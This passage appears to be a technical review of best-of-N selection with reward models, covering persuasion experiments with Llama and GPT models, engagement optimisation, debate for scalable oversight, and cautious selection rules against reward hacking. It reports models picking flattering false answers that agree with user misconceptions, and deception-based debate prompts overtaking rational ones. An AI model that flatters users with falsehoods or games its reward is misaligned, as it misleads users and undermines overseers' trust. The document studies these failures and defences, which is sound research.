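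Repeating the selection at every turn has a much stronger effect than choosing once among 12 replies. By the formula for KL divergence given earlier, one such choice shifts a reply by up to 1.57 nats. Seven such choices in a row can shift the conversation by about 11 nats, as much as choosing the best of roughly 160,000 single answers.

None of the reward model's training targets measures truth, so a false claim scores well if similar claims tend to come before a change of opinion. The positions being argued are political opinions, so accuracy here means the accuracy of the factual claims that a model makes to support them. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim from 0 to 100, and those rated above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of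 two professional fact-checkers.

### Open models and commercial models

The second study applied selection to two open Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. It also tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, here 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study. Participants were randomly assigned to talk to a model with selection, fine-tuning, both or neither. The table gives the effect of each method, and asterisks mark estimates that differ significantly from zero.

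| Method and models | Persuasion (points) | Claims per conversation | Share of claims accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, open models | +2.32* | +1.15* | −2.22* |
| Supervised fine-tuning, open models | +0.26 | +0.42* | +4.89* |
| Selection, commercial models, study 2 | −0.08 | +0.11 | −1.20 |
| Selection, commercial models, study 3 | +0.80* | +0.32 | −0.30 |

In the open models, selection added 2.32 points to a baseline effect of 7.3. The smaller Llama gained the most, going from 5.9 points to 9.0. It matched or slightly exceeded the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a far larger model, which moved people by about 8.6 points without selection.

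The fall in accuracy is small, and the rise in claims partly offsets it. Suppose a model makes 5.6 claims per conversation, the average over all the conditions in the experiment, and 80% of them are accurate. Under the effects in the table, accurate claims would rise from about 4.5 to 5.3 and inaccurate ones from 1.1 to 1.5. About a third of the added claims would be false.

Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, barely changed persuasion but raised accuracy by almost five points, although all its training examples were persuasive conversations. A likely reason is that the Llama models learned to imitate more accurate models. Hackenburg and colleagues had excluded conversations with the six weakest models, and among models with the same conversational training, larger ones made more accurate claims. Training on persuasive conversations therefore does not necessarily make a model less accurate.

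The commercial models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and Grok-3 from xAI. Averaged over both studies, selection made them 0.63 points more persuasive, from a baseline of 9.8. Neither study found a significant change in accuracy. In the third study, the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.08 points to a rise of 0.47, which excludes a drop as large as the one in the open models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less variety to choose from. If so, this would have limited both the gain in persuasion and any loss of accuracy.

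### Did the false claims do the persuading?

Selection made the open models both more persuasive and less accurate, but the false claims may not have caused the gain in persuasion. To test this, Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama to use fabricated information. Compared with a prompt that asked only for facts and evidence, this instruction lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.51 points, slightly more than selection had. Persuasion did not rise, with an estimated change of −0.73 points and a confidence interval from −1.74 to +0.28. If a two-point loss of accuracy had produced the gain from selection, the instruction to fabricate should have produced a similar gain, and the interval rules that out.

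Falsehoods selected by a reward model might still persuade people, even though the test suggests that falsehoods in general do not. A model told to fabricate does not screen its false claims for persuasiveness, whereas a reward model can pick out the occasional one that persuades unusually well. Researchers could check this by correcting the false claims in selected replies and showing the original and corrected versions to different people.

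A second analysis compared the experimental conditions, relating the average change in attitude to the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. With the total held constant, having more inaccurate claims never predicted more persuasion. In the third study, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with about 0.01. In the second study the figures were 0.49 and 0.14, but the difference between them was not significant. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from ordering models to fabricate, because the conditions also differed in model and prompt. In the first study, for example, inaccurate claims appeared to reduce persuasion sharply, but the smallest models were both unpersuasive and inaccurate, which could produce that pattern even if the claims themselves had no effect.

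Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the number of checkable claims, which they call information density, is what persuades people. Across the eight prompts they tried, each extra claim went with 0.30 points more persuasion. The number of claims explains much of the variation between their conditions, but little of the effect of selection on the open models. At that rate, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, or 15% of the observed gain. Even the steeper rate of 0.49 from the second study would account for only a quarter. Most of the gain seems to have come from something other than the number of claims, perhaps more relevant claims or a better response to what the person had just said. Participants did rate the conversations with selected replies as more informative, by 3.3 points out of 100.

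### Do models run short of reliable facts?

If false claims do not persuade, the drop in accuracy may be a by-product of models giving more information. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the research, suggests that as models add more information, they run out of facts they can state reliably and turn to weaker material. For example, a model arguing for free bus travel might have four solid statistics about it. If asked for 20, it would have to use unreliable or invented ones.

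The effects of prompting fit this account well. When told to emphasise facts and evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. If the counts were exactly 25 and 10, only about half of the 15 additional claims would be accurate.

The account fits selection less well, because one extra claim per conversation seems too few to exhaust a model's knowledge of a political issue, and supervised fine-tuning raised both the number of claims and their accuracy. Selection may instead favour a style of claim that is more often wrong. "Ridership rose 37% in two years" may persuade better than "ridership rose", but it is also easier to get wrong. Accuracy would then fall even if the number of claims stayed the same.

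These explanations lead to different predictions. If models run short of facts, their later claims in a conversation should be less accurate than their earlier ones, and giving them verified facts should remove most of the drop in accuracy. A more direct test would be to fact-check the 11 replies that the reward model rejected at each turn of the second study. This would show whether the selected reply was less accurate than rejected replies that made the same number of claims. If it was, a shortage of facts could not be the whole explanation. AISI says it intends to study the relationship further, and stresses that the results do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones.

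### Prompts and developer training had larger effects

The largest losses of accuracy in these studies came from the prompt that emphasised facts and evidence, not from selection. The prompt lowered the share of accurate claims by 16 points in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o. In GPT-4.5 it lowered the share by 14 points in the second study and 10 in the third. It was also the most persuasive of the eight prompts, moving people 27% further than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

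OpenAI's own training made a difference of similar size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat the two versions as equal in scale and attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training. OpenAI has not disclosed what that training involved, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reward for persuasive or pleasing answers contributed.

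The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training method and use of personal information. These conversations moved people's opinions by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conditions. That 30% reflects all the methods together, mostly the choice of model and prompt, so it doesn't measure the effect of best-of-N selection alone.

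Selection could lower accuracy more if the candidate replies came from different prompts. In these studies, the reward model chose only among replies that a model had written under the same prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that choosing across prompts would persuade people more. Because the facts-and-evidence prompt was the most persuasive, the reward model would probably often pick replies written under it, and in models like GPT-4.5 accuracy might then fall by closer to 10 points than 2.

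### Selection for engagement

Companies may care more about keeping users talking than about changing their minds. In 2023, Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research tested selection for this purpose on the company's app, which lets people chat with invented characters (*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*). They trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour and used it to reject low-scoring candidate replies before users saw them. In trials on groups of 10,000 new daily users, average conversation length rose by up to 70%. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, user retention rose by more than 30%.

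These results show that selection can keep people talking, but the researchers did not test whether the replies were true. By the covariance identity, the effect on accuracy depends on whether the most engaging candidates are false more often than the others. With an invented character, there is often no fact to get wrong. If someone asks a chatbot about a lump in their neck, an alarming false reply might keep them typing, but so might a careful explanation that invites questions. A short, complete true answer is at a clear disadvantage, though, because it settles the matter and lets the user leave.

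### Why an opponent could help

In the political studies, a single model argued for one side without an opponent. In debate, two language models argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides which answer is right. AI safety researchers study debate as a way for people to supervise models with more knowledge than they have.

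A calculation shows how an opponent can change the effect of selection. Suppose the persuasiveness scores of arguments for the true answer average 0.5 and those for the false answer average 0, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lone adviser argues for each answer half the time, and the judge believes any argument that scores above 0.25, the best cut-off without selection. In a debate, the judge sides with whichever argument scores higher. The table shows how often the judge is right when each speaker presents the most persuasive of N arguments.

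| | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone adviser | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Debate | 64% | 70% | 75% |
| Debate, with false arguments varying 1.5 times as much | 61% | 50% | 35% |

With a lone adviser, selection lifts nearly every argument above the judge's cut-off. By N = 16 the judge believes whatever the adviser argues and is right about half the time. A judge who knew about the selection and raised the cut-off to 2 would be right 68% of the time, but real readers rarely know how many drafts a reply was chosen from. In a debate, both sides gain equally from selection, so the gains cancel out. Selection also makes the strength of each side's best argument more predictable, so luck matters less and the side arguing for the truth wins more often with its half-point advantage.

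The last row shows how this protection can fail. A debater defending a false answer may be freer to invent evidence, so its arguments may vary more in persuasiveness. Strong selection then favours the false side even though its average argument is still weaker, just as strong selection favours bad answers when a reward model's errors vary more on them.

### Debates between persuasive models

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested best-of-N selection in debate. One debater defended the right answer to a question about a long story, and the other defended a wrong one. Both debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by applying best-of-N selection at each turn, with a language model rating how convincing each argument was. With debate, language model judges chose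 the right answer 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges were less accurate with a single adviser than with a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

Khan and colleagues' set-up resembles the second row of the table more than the third. Both debaters could use the same amount of selection, and every question had one right answer in the text. Debaters could quote the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine, so inventing evidence was risky. The political studies had none of these safeguards. The result therefore supports selecting for persuasiveness when two sides compete on equal terms over evidence that the judge can trust, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a chatbot answering alone.

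Later work found a similar pattern when selecting instructions instead of individual arguments. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 prompts describing debating strategies, such as appeals to reason, authority or emotion. For 20 generations, they held tournaments between the prompts, discarded the lower half in each of seven categories, and had a language model write variations on the rest. One version of the tournament rewarded prompts for winning debates, and another rewarded pairs of prompts for leading the judge to the right answer. On new questions, the prompts selected for winning did as well as or better than those selected for truth, and their accuracy fell less between the training questions and the new ones.

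In one run with a 7-billion-parameter model, a prompt's tournament rating correlated with judge accuracy at 0.89. This probably overstates the link among competent debaters. Reedi and colleagues kept the worst prompts in a category called "Inept" as a comparison group, and a cluster of prompts that both lose debates and mislead judges will raise the correlation. The run also tested only 10 questions. In a larger run with 100 questions, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rationality in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues do not report this as a loss of accuracy, but it is a reason to check what happens when selection runs longer.

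In all of these experiments, the judge could not see the text that the debaters were arguing about. Debate looks less useful without that restriction. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, cite 2024 work by Kenton and colleagues in which debate could leave judges less accurate than if they had answered the question themselves. Jiang and colleagues studied judges who were less capable than the debaters, rather than judges who lacked access to a text. They gave these judges graduate-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. After a debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time on average, which is about chance. They were right 57.0% of the time when they read the two models' separate arguments, with no exchange between the models.

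Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the debate with a joint search for the source of the disagreement. In each of up to five rounds, each model lists the points where the two disagree, assesses which has the stronger case on each, and then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The judge sees the outcome and decides. Accuracy rose to 62.1%, although always believing the stronger of the two models would have given 64.6%. The advantage over debate depended on the judge. With one pair of models, the weakest judges gained 6.3 points on average from the joint search, while stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

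The debates in this comparison used no selection, so their poor results don't show whether choosing persuasive arguments helps or harms. Jiang and colleagues tested selection only in the collaborative format, on 126 science questions. In each round, one model wrote one, two or four versions of its argument, and the other model, told not to check facts, picked the most persuasive. When GPT-4o's arguments were selected this way, the judge was right on 85 questions with one version, 90 with two and 89 with four. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 85, 87 and 84. With so few questions, these differences could easily be chance, and choosing among four candidates is only mild selection.

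The two models ended in agreement at least 96% of the time, and the judge then almost always accepted their shared answer. In this format, a persuasive argument could therefore affect the result mainly by changing the other model's answer, and that model was far better than the judge at spotting mistakes.

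## Can a more cautious selection rule prevent the damage?

Cautious selection rules can prevent much of the damage from rare answers that the reward model overrates, which plain best-of-N selection picks more often as N grows. These rules still use the reward model but limit the influence of its highest scores. They protect much less against false answers that the base model writes often.

### Choosing N with the help of true scores

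The simplest precaution is to stop at a smaller N. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point beyond which true quality falls the hacking threshold, and propose an algorithm called HedgeTune to find it. The developer needs a batch of answers with both a proxy score and a true score, perhaps from a judge that would cost too much to run on every query. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and solves for N in

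$$\int_0^1 v(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0,$$

where $v(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at percentile $u$. The left-hand side is the rate at which average true quality changes with N. Raising N slightly gives more weight to answers above the percentile $e^{-1/N}$ and less to those below it, and at the solution the two effects cancel. The dividing line is the 94th percentile at N = 16 and the 98th at N = 64.

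Average true quality can change direction more than once as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state as a theorem that it does so at most once, whatever the pattern of true quality. In the earlier example, the top 1% of answers were false 60% of the time. If the top 0.01% were all true, the share of false answers would fall from 20% at N = 1 to 13% at N = 4, rise to 41% at N = 100, and then fall to 22% at N = 10,000. The theorem holds if true quality rises with rank up to some point and falls after it. Otherwise the equation can have several solutions, and a developer has to compare them.

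Calibrating N once also means using the same N for every prompt. If the reward model scores corrections higher on most prompts but scores a false belief higher on the others, the N that works best on average is too large for those other prompts.

### Choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores

Soft best-of-N selection keeps all N candidates in play and returns candidate $i$ with probability

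$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\beta r(x,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\beta r(x,y_j)}}.$$

With a very large $\beta$, the rule is plain best-of-N selection, and with $\beta=0$ it ignores the scores and picks a candidate at random. In the Great Wall example with $\beta=1$, it picks the flattering false answer about 60% of the time instead of always, and one of the two true answers 37% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to zero raises the 37% to its maximum of 50%, because two of the four candidates are true.

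For scores rescaled to spread evenly between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues prove that soft selection shifts the base model by at most

$$\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)e^{-\beta}}$$

nats. As N grows, this limit approaches $\beta$, so extra candidates can never push the shift beyond $\beta$ nats. With 64 candidates and $\beta=1$ the limit is 0.97 nats, compared with 3.175 for plain selection. They find that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

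HedgeTune can set $\beta$ in the same way as it sets $N$. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 answers to one summarisation prompt, using an artificial proxy that matched true quality except among the top-scoring answers, where higher proxy scores meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5%, soft selection with the best $\beta$ gave about 10% more true quality than plain selection, starting from around 50 candidates. They also ran a more realistic test using Gao and colleagues' gold-model design, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. With the best $\beta$, soft selection reached the peak gold score without the later decline. When a small reward model's scores conflicted with the gold model's throughout, the best $\beta$ was zero, which is equivalent to not selecting at all.

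Another proposed rule is to draw N from a Poisson distribution. This closely imitates the exponential weighting targeted in reinforcement learning, with at most 0.007 extra nats if scores are evenly spread. The rule has one setting instead of two, but it still needs calibration because true quality can peak and then fall under this rule too.

### A bonus for typical answers

Another approach is to reward a candidate for resembling the others. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, select the candidate with the highest value of

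$$r(x,y_i)+\lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathrm{sim}(y_i,y_j).$$

The similarity comes from an embedding model, which turns texts with similar content into similar lists of numbers. With $\lambda=0$ the method is plain best-of-N selection, and with a very large $\lambda$ it returns the most typical candidate regardless of score. The best $\lambda$ ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the prompts and the reward model, but about ten development prompts were enough to find a good value. The method compares every pair of candidates, so N = 128 requires 8,128 comparisons.

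Subtracting a KL divergence, as reinforcement learning does, works badly here. For a single answer, it penalizes improbable wording, so "Yes I will do it." and "Yes I'll do it." count as entirely different answers. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) compares both versions with plain selection across five reward models and three sets of prompts. The KL version never won more than half the time. The similarity version helped mainly when the reward model was nearly useless, as the table shows. The percentages are win rates against plain best-of-128 selection, judged by another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B.

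| Prompts and reward model | Correlation with the judge's ranking | Similarity bonus | Most typical candidate | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, SHP-Large | 0.09 | 62.2% | 57.4% | 52.7% |
| Harmlessness, SHP-XL | 0.14 | 57.1% | 50.7% | 46.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, OASST | 0.39 | 50.6% | 36.0% | 20.5% |
| Helpfulness, RM-Mistral-7B | 0.75 | 49.9% | 6.1% | 0.8% |

In the first row, even a random candidate beat the one with the highest score. A developer with this result would do better to replace the reward model than to correct for its errors.

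Ichihara and colleagues also tried a penalty on short answers, which did about as well as the similarity bonus, winning between 49.9% and 54.8% of the time. Because the penalty depends only on length, its wins may be due more to the judge's bias toward longer answers than to the quality of the answers.

A randomised version of the similarity rule provably guards against the worst case among a set of reward model errors, but the set includes only errors that are nearly equal for similar answers. This assumption fits truthfulness poorly. "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" and "The Great Wall is not visible from the Moon" can have very similar embeddings, yet a reward model may badly overrate one of them.

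### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues designed InferenceTimePessimism so that the number of candidates no longer controls how hard selection pushes. A separate setting, written $\gamma$ here, does that. The algorithm aims to multiply each answer's base probability by

$$w(y)=\max\left\{0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-t}{\gamma}\right\},$$

so answers that score below a threshold $t$ drop out, and the weight of the others rises in a straight line with their score. It works as follows:

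1. Draw N answers from the base model and score them.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the average of $w$ over these answers is 1.
3. Draw a second batch of N answers and go through them one at a time, accepting each with probability $w(y)/M$, where $M$ is the weight of the highest possible score. Return the first one accepted.
4. If every answer fails, return one further draw without any selection.

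If the four Great Wall candidates represented the base model's answers exactly, setting $\gamma=1$ would put the threshold at 0.03. The procedure would return the flattering false answer about 57% of the time, the full correction 39% and the bare "No" 4%. It would never return "It depends", which scores below the threshold.

The linear rule limits the damage from an overrated answer. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.05$, no answer can become more than 21 times as common as it was before selection. An exponential rule of comparable strength could allow a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, and would need a similar number of draws. Once N is large enough for the chosen $\gamma$, extra candidates only bring the procedure closer to its target distribution.

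The guarantee uses the same quantities as the earlier bound for best-of-N: $\varepsilon$, the reward model's typical error, and C, which measures how rarely the base model writes good answers. Leaving out constants, the shortfall in expected reward is at most

$$\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}+\gamma C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\gamma}.$$

Increasing $\gamma$ limits the harm from inaccurate scores but also reduces the benefit from accurate ones. The best choice is $\gamma=\varepsilon/\sqrt C$, but a developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$ or $C$ and has to tune $\gamma$ on questions with known answers.

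Huang and colleagues compared this rule at its best $\gamma$ with plain selection from 8,192 candidates. With Phi-3-Mini and the weak reward model OASST, plain selection lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while the cautious rule raised it by 0.9%, which is within the margin of error. The cautious rule therefore prevented the damage but added little. Across three tests and four reward models, it had the higher average in 8 of 12 cases, but many of the differences were not significant. The comparison also favours the cautious rule because Huang and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ but not N. Sriraman and Block found that plain selection was mostly better once N was tuned.

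### Caution: penalising answers the reward model finds unfamiliar

A rule that limits every answer's weight in the same way also holds back unusual good answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead estimate how unfamiliar each answer is to the reward model and subtract a penalty from its score. They adapted the idea from curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward a program for reaching situations it predicts badly, but they use the prediction error to penalize answers instead.

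The target of the prediction is the reward model's own internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers $T(x,y)$ taken from one of its layers. A small second network, $P$, learns to predict this list. Its training data are answers that the base model wrote to practice questions, with no labels for which are correct. Training minimises the squared distance between prediction and target, so $P$ becomes accurate on the kinds of answers it has seen often. At selection time, each candidate's score is

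$$\hat r(x,y)-\lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

and the candidate with the highest result wins. The extra computation per candidate is about the same as for scoring it once more. In a simplified setting where true quality is a linear function of an answer's features, Yu and colleagues prove that the gain over plain selection grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{\log N}$.

They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, after training $P$ only on GSM8K practice questions. MATH-500 contains harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

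| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution raised accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 percentage points. Yu and colleagues describe its performance as rising steadily with N, but it fell by 1.5 points from its peak. On the other two tests, combining the penalty with the reward model beat plain selection but did worse than using the penalty alone. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy with the combined score fell by 7.5 points between its best N and N = 512.

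The choice of target made a large difference. When $P$ learned to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features, accuracy at N = 512 on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9%. A more powerful $P$ predicted the features better but led to slightly worse selections, because it also predicted the features of unusual answers well.

The penalty partly detects formatting. In one published case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The solution also lacked the required final line with the answer, which typical answers include. Formatting errors like this may explain some of the collapse on BigBench-Hard, where many tasks are multiple-choice and guessing should score well above 1.7%. If so, some of the penalty's benefit comes from returning answers that the grader can read.

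### Combining several reward models

A developer can score each answer with several reward models that make different mistakes. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of one model's overestimate, while using the lowest score means an answer is selected only if every model rates it well. If each of five reward models independently overrates a certain bad answer 10% of the time, all five do so once in 100,000 times. But using the lowest score can also reject good answers. If each model independently underrates a certain good answer 10% of the time, at least one of the five does so 41% of the time.

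Two papers from 2023 established this approach for language models. Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* that it reduces the problem, but Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* that it does not eliminate reward hacking.

The limit comes from errors that the members share. Wang and colleagues work this out for questions with two possible answers, where each model's evidence for the correct one is normally distributed and every pair of models has correlation $\eta$. If a single model is right with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then a combination of $m$ equally good models is right with probability

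$$\Phi\left(z\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{1+\eta(m-1)}}\right).$$

Five independent models that are each right 70% of the time are together right 88% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are together right only 75% of the time, and adding more models would not raise that above 77%. Reward models trained on choices by people who believe the Great Wall myth will tend to share that mistake, so neither averaging their scores nor taking the lowest one will reveal it.

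Wang and colleagues learn a separate weight for each member of the ensemble from questions with known answers. The base model's own probability for an answer is one of the members, and its weight works like a temperature setting. Weights can be negative, so a scorer that is wrong more often than chance can still help by having its scores reversed. On GSM8K they pooled four language models, using the probability each gives to an answer as its score, and calibrated the weights on 200 questions. With the weakest base model, accuracy rose from 43.7% without selection to 62.8%, compared with 59.4% for the best simpler selection rule and 55.5% for equal weights. With the strongest base model, the learned weights did no better than simpler rules. The gains depend on having questions with known answers as well as on the number of models.

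### Majority-of-the-Bests

When a program can count how often each final answer occurs, a developer can combine selection with voting. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Majority of the Bests* that the result of best-of-N selection is partly luck. On about 175 of 500 mathematics problems, best-of-64 selection found the right answer between 10% and 90% of the time. If the right answer is the most likely result of selection, always returning the most likely result is better than running selection once.

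The method draws N answers and scores each once. It then forms thousands of small groups of $m$ answers by sampling from the N with replacement, takes the highest scorer in each group, and returns the conclusion that wins most often. If the groups were as large as N, the top-scoring answer would appear in about 63% of them and win each of those, so the method would return the same conclusion as ordinary best-of-N. A group size of $\sqrt N$ works well.

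In the Great Wall example, N = 4 gives groups of two. The flattering "Yes" wins every group that includes it, which is 44% of them. The full correction wins 31% and the bare "No" wins 19%, so the conclusion "No" wins 50% and the method returns it. Plain selection returned the false answer from the same candidates and scores.

Rakhsha and colleagues report that the method improved on plain selection in 25 of 30 combinations of test, base model and reward model. On 500 harder mathematics problems with N = 128, the gains were between 2.5 and 11.4 percentage points. With one pair of models, accuracy rose by about 7.5 points on chemistry questions but did not improve on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. If the most likely outcome is wrong, the method returns a wrong answer almost every time, whereas plain selection might find the right one by chance.

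### A common falsehood is not unusual

Most of these methods protect against answers that are rare under the base model, but popular misconceptions and routine compliments are not rare. Suppose 30% of a base model's answers agree with a user's false belief, and the reward model ranks all of them above the corrections. Best-of-4 selection returns an agreeing answer 76% of the time. Even returning one every time would make these answers only 3.3 times as common and shift the model by 1.2 nats. A rule that lets an answer become up to 21 times as common would therefore not prevent it.

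Selection rules that prefer typical answers have the same weakness. In the caution method, a small network learns from the base model's usual answers, so a familiar myth in a familiar style gets a low penalty. If most candidates repeat the myth, their resemblance to one another gives each a higher similarity bonus than a single answer that corrects it. Voting among the winners of small groups also tends to favour the myth when most candidates repeat it.

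No refinement of these rules can fully solve the problem. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method using only the base model's answers and probabilities and the reward model's scores, there are cases in which the expected reward falls short by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. A large error on common answers makes $\varepsilon$ large, and these inputs don't show which answers the error affects. Calibration on true scores adds the missing information, but tuning N or $\beta$ can at most turn selection off, which leaves the base model's rate of false answers.

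There is also little evidence on truthfulness. The experiments described above mostly measured performance on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, or scores from a second reward model. The closest they came to measuring factual accuracy was with multiple-choice tests. InferenceTimePessimism and Majority-of-the-Bests were both tested on chemistry questions, Majority-of-the-Bests was also tested on CommonsenseQA, and the weighted ensemble was tested on illustrated science questions with an artificial reward model. Such tests don't check the claims in a free-form answer or show whether a model goes along with a user's mistake.

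A more cautious selection rule could even make some answers less truthful. When Sharma and colleagues tested a model prompted to defend misconceptions, truthful answers were unusual, so a rule that penalized unusual answers would probably have selected truthful ones less often.

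## How can truthfulness be made a condition of selection?

To keep selection from returning popular myths, a developer needs a separate estimate, $t(x,y)$, between 0 and 1, of how likely each candidate is to be true. This estimate might come from a search of reliable sources or from a second model trained to spot errors.

One way to use the estimate is as a gate. The developer sets a threshold $\tau$, discards every candidate below it, and ranks the rest by proxy score:

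$$i^*=\arg\max_{i:\;t(x,y_i)\ge\tau} r(x,y_i).$$

The other is a weighted sum, which ranks all the candidates by a mixture of the two numbers:

$$i^*=\arg\max_i\;\big[r(x,y_i)+\lambda\,t(x,y_i)\big].$$

Adding $\lambda t$ gives the same ranking as subtracting a penalty of $\lambda(1-t)$, so a weighted sum is a penalty on probable falsehood.

### Five candidates

The table adds a fifth candidate to the Great Wall example, along with invented truth estimates. The gate's threshold is 0.8.

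| Candidate | Proxy score | Truth estimate | Sum, λ = 0.5 | Sum, λ = 1 | Passes gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "No", with a full explanation | 1.6 | 0.95 | 2.08 | **2.55** | **Yes** |
| 2. "No." | 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.17 | Yes |
| 3. "It depends on the weather…" | −0.5 | 0.30 | −0.35 | −0.20 | No |
| 4. "Yes, and what a lovely thing to share…" | 2.3 | 0.10 | **2.35** | 2.40 | No |
| 5. "Astronauts have photographed the Wall from space!" | 1.4 | 0.90 | 1.85 | 2.30 | Yes |

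With λ = 0.5, the weighted sum returns the flattering false answer, because its 0.7 lead in proxy score outweighs the 0.43 it loses on truth. With λ = 1, the full explanation wins, but a slightly more flattering false answer with a proxy score of 2.5 would beat it. For any fixed λ, a high enough proxy score can outweigh a low truth estimate. The gate returns the full explanation no matter how high candidate 4's proxy score is.

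Raising λ above 70 causes a different problem. The sum then selects the bare "No" over the full explanation because the truth estimate for "No" is 0.02 higher. The gate avoids this by treating estimates of 0.95 and 0.97 alike, but it rejects 0.79 and accepts 0.81, so a small error in the estimate can remove a good answer.

If the base model had produced only candidates 3 and 4, the weighted sum with λ = 1 would have returned candidate 4 despite its truth estimate of 0.10, while the gate would have returned nothing. The developer would then have to choose between having the system answer "I don't know", drawing more candidates, and lowering the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to accept either of these candidates would result in a false answer.

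### LaMDA, GopherCite and Sparrow

Three systems from 2022 built rules of this kind. Google's chatbot LaMDA had a gate, but the gate tested safety. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, describe how the system dropped candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the others by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible})+P(\text{specific})+P(\text{interesting}).$$

A reply can be sensible, specific and interesting but still false. LaMDA dealt with facts mainly by rewriting answers: the model wrote search queries about its draft and revised it using the results. In one example, the model first wrote that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Joan Miró, though Miró's career was nearly over when she began to exhibit. The search results did not support this, and the model replaced it with a sourced remark about her flower arranging. With this step, 73.2%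 of the replies that made claims about the world were attributable to known sources.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model whose candidates each contain an answer and, as evidence, a quotation from a web page. Constrained sampling ensures that the quotation matches the page word for word. A reward model then selects the best of up to 64 candidates. It was trained on people's choices between answers and their judgments of whether each answer was plausible and supported by its quotation. If the selected candidate's score is below a fixed threshold, the system outputs "I don't know" instead.

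On 115 factual questions, picking the best of 64 candidates raised the share of plausible and supported answers from 50% to 80% for one version of the model. On 121 questions that called for longer explanations, the best version reached 67%. When the system declined to answer about 30% of the questions, these shares rose to over 90% and over 80% of the questions it did answer. Declining in this way is a weaker safeguard than a separate truth gate because the same score both ranks the candidates and decides whether to answer, so an answer that the reward model overrates can pass both tests.

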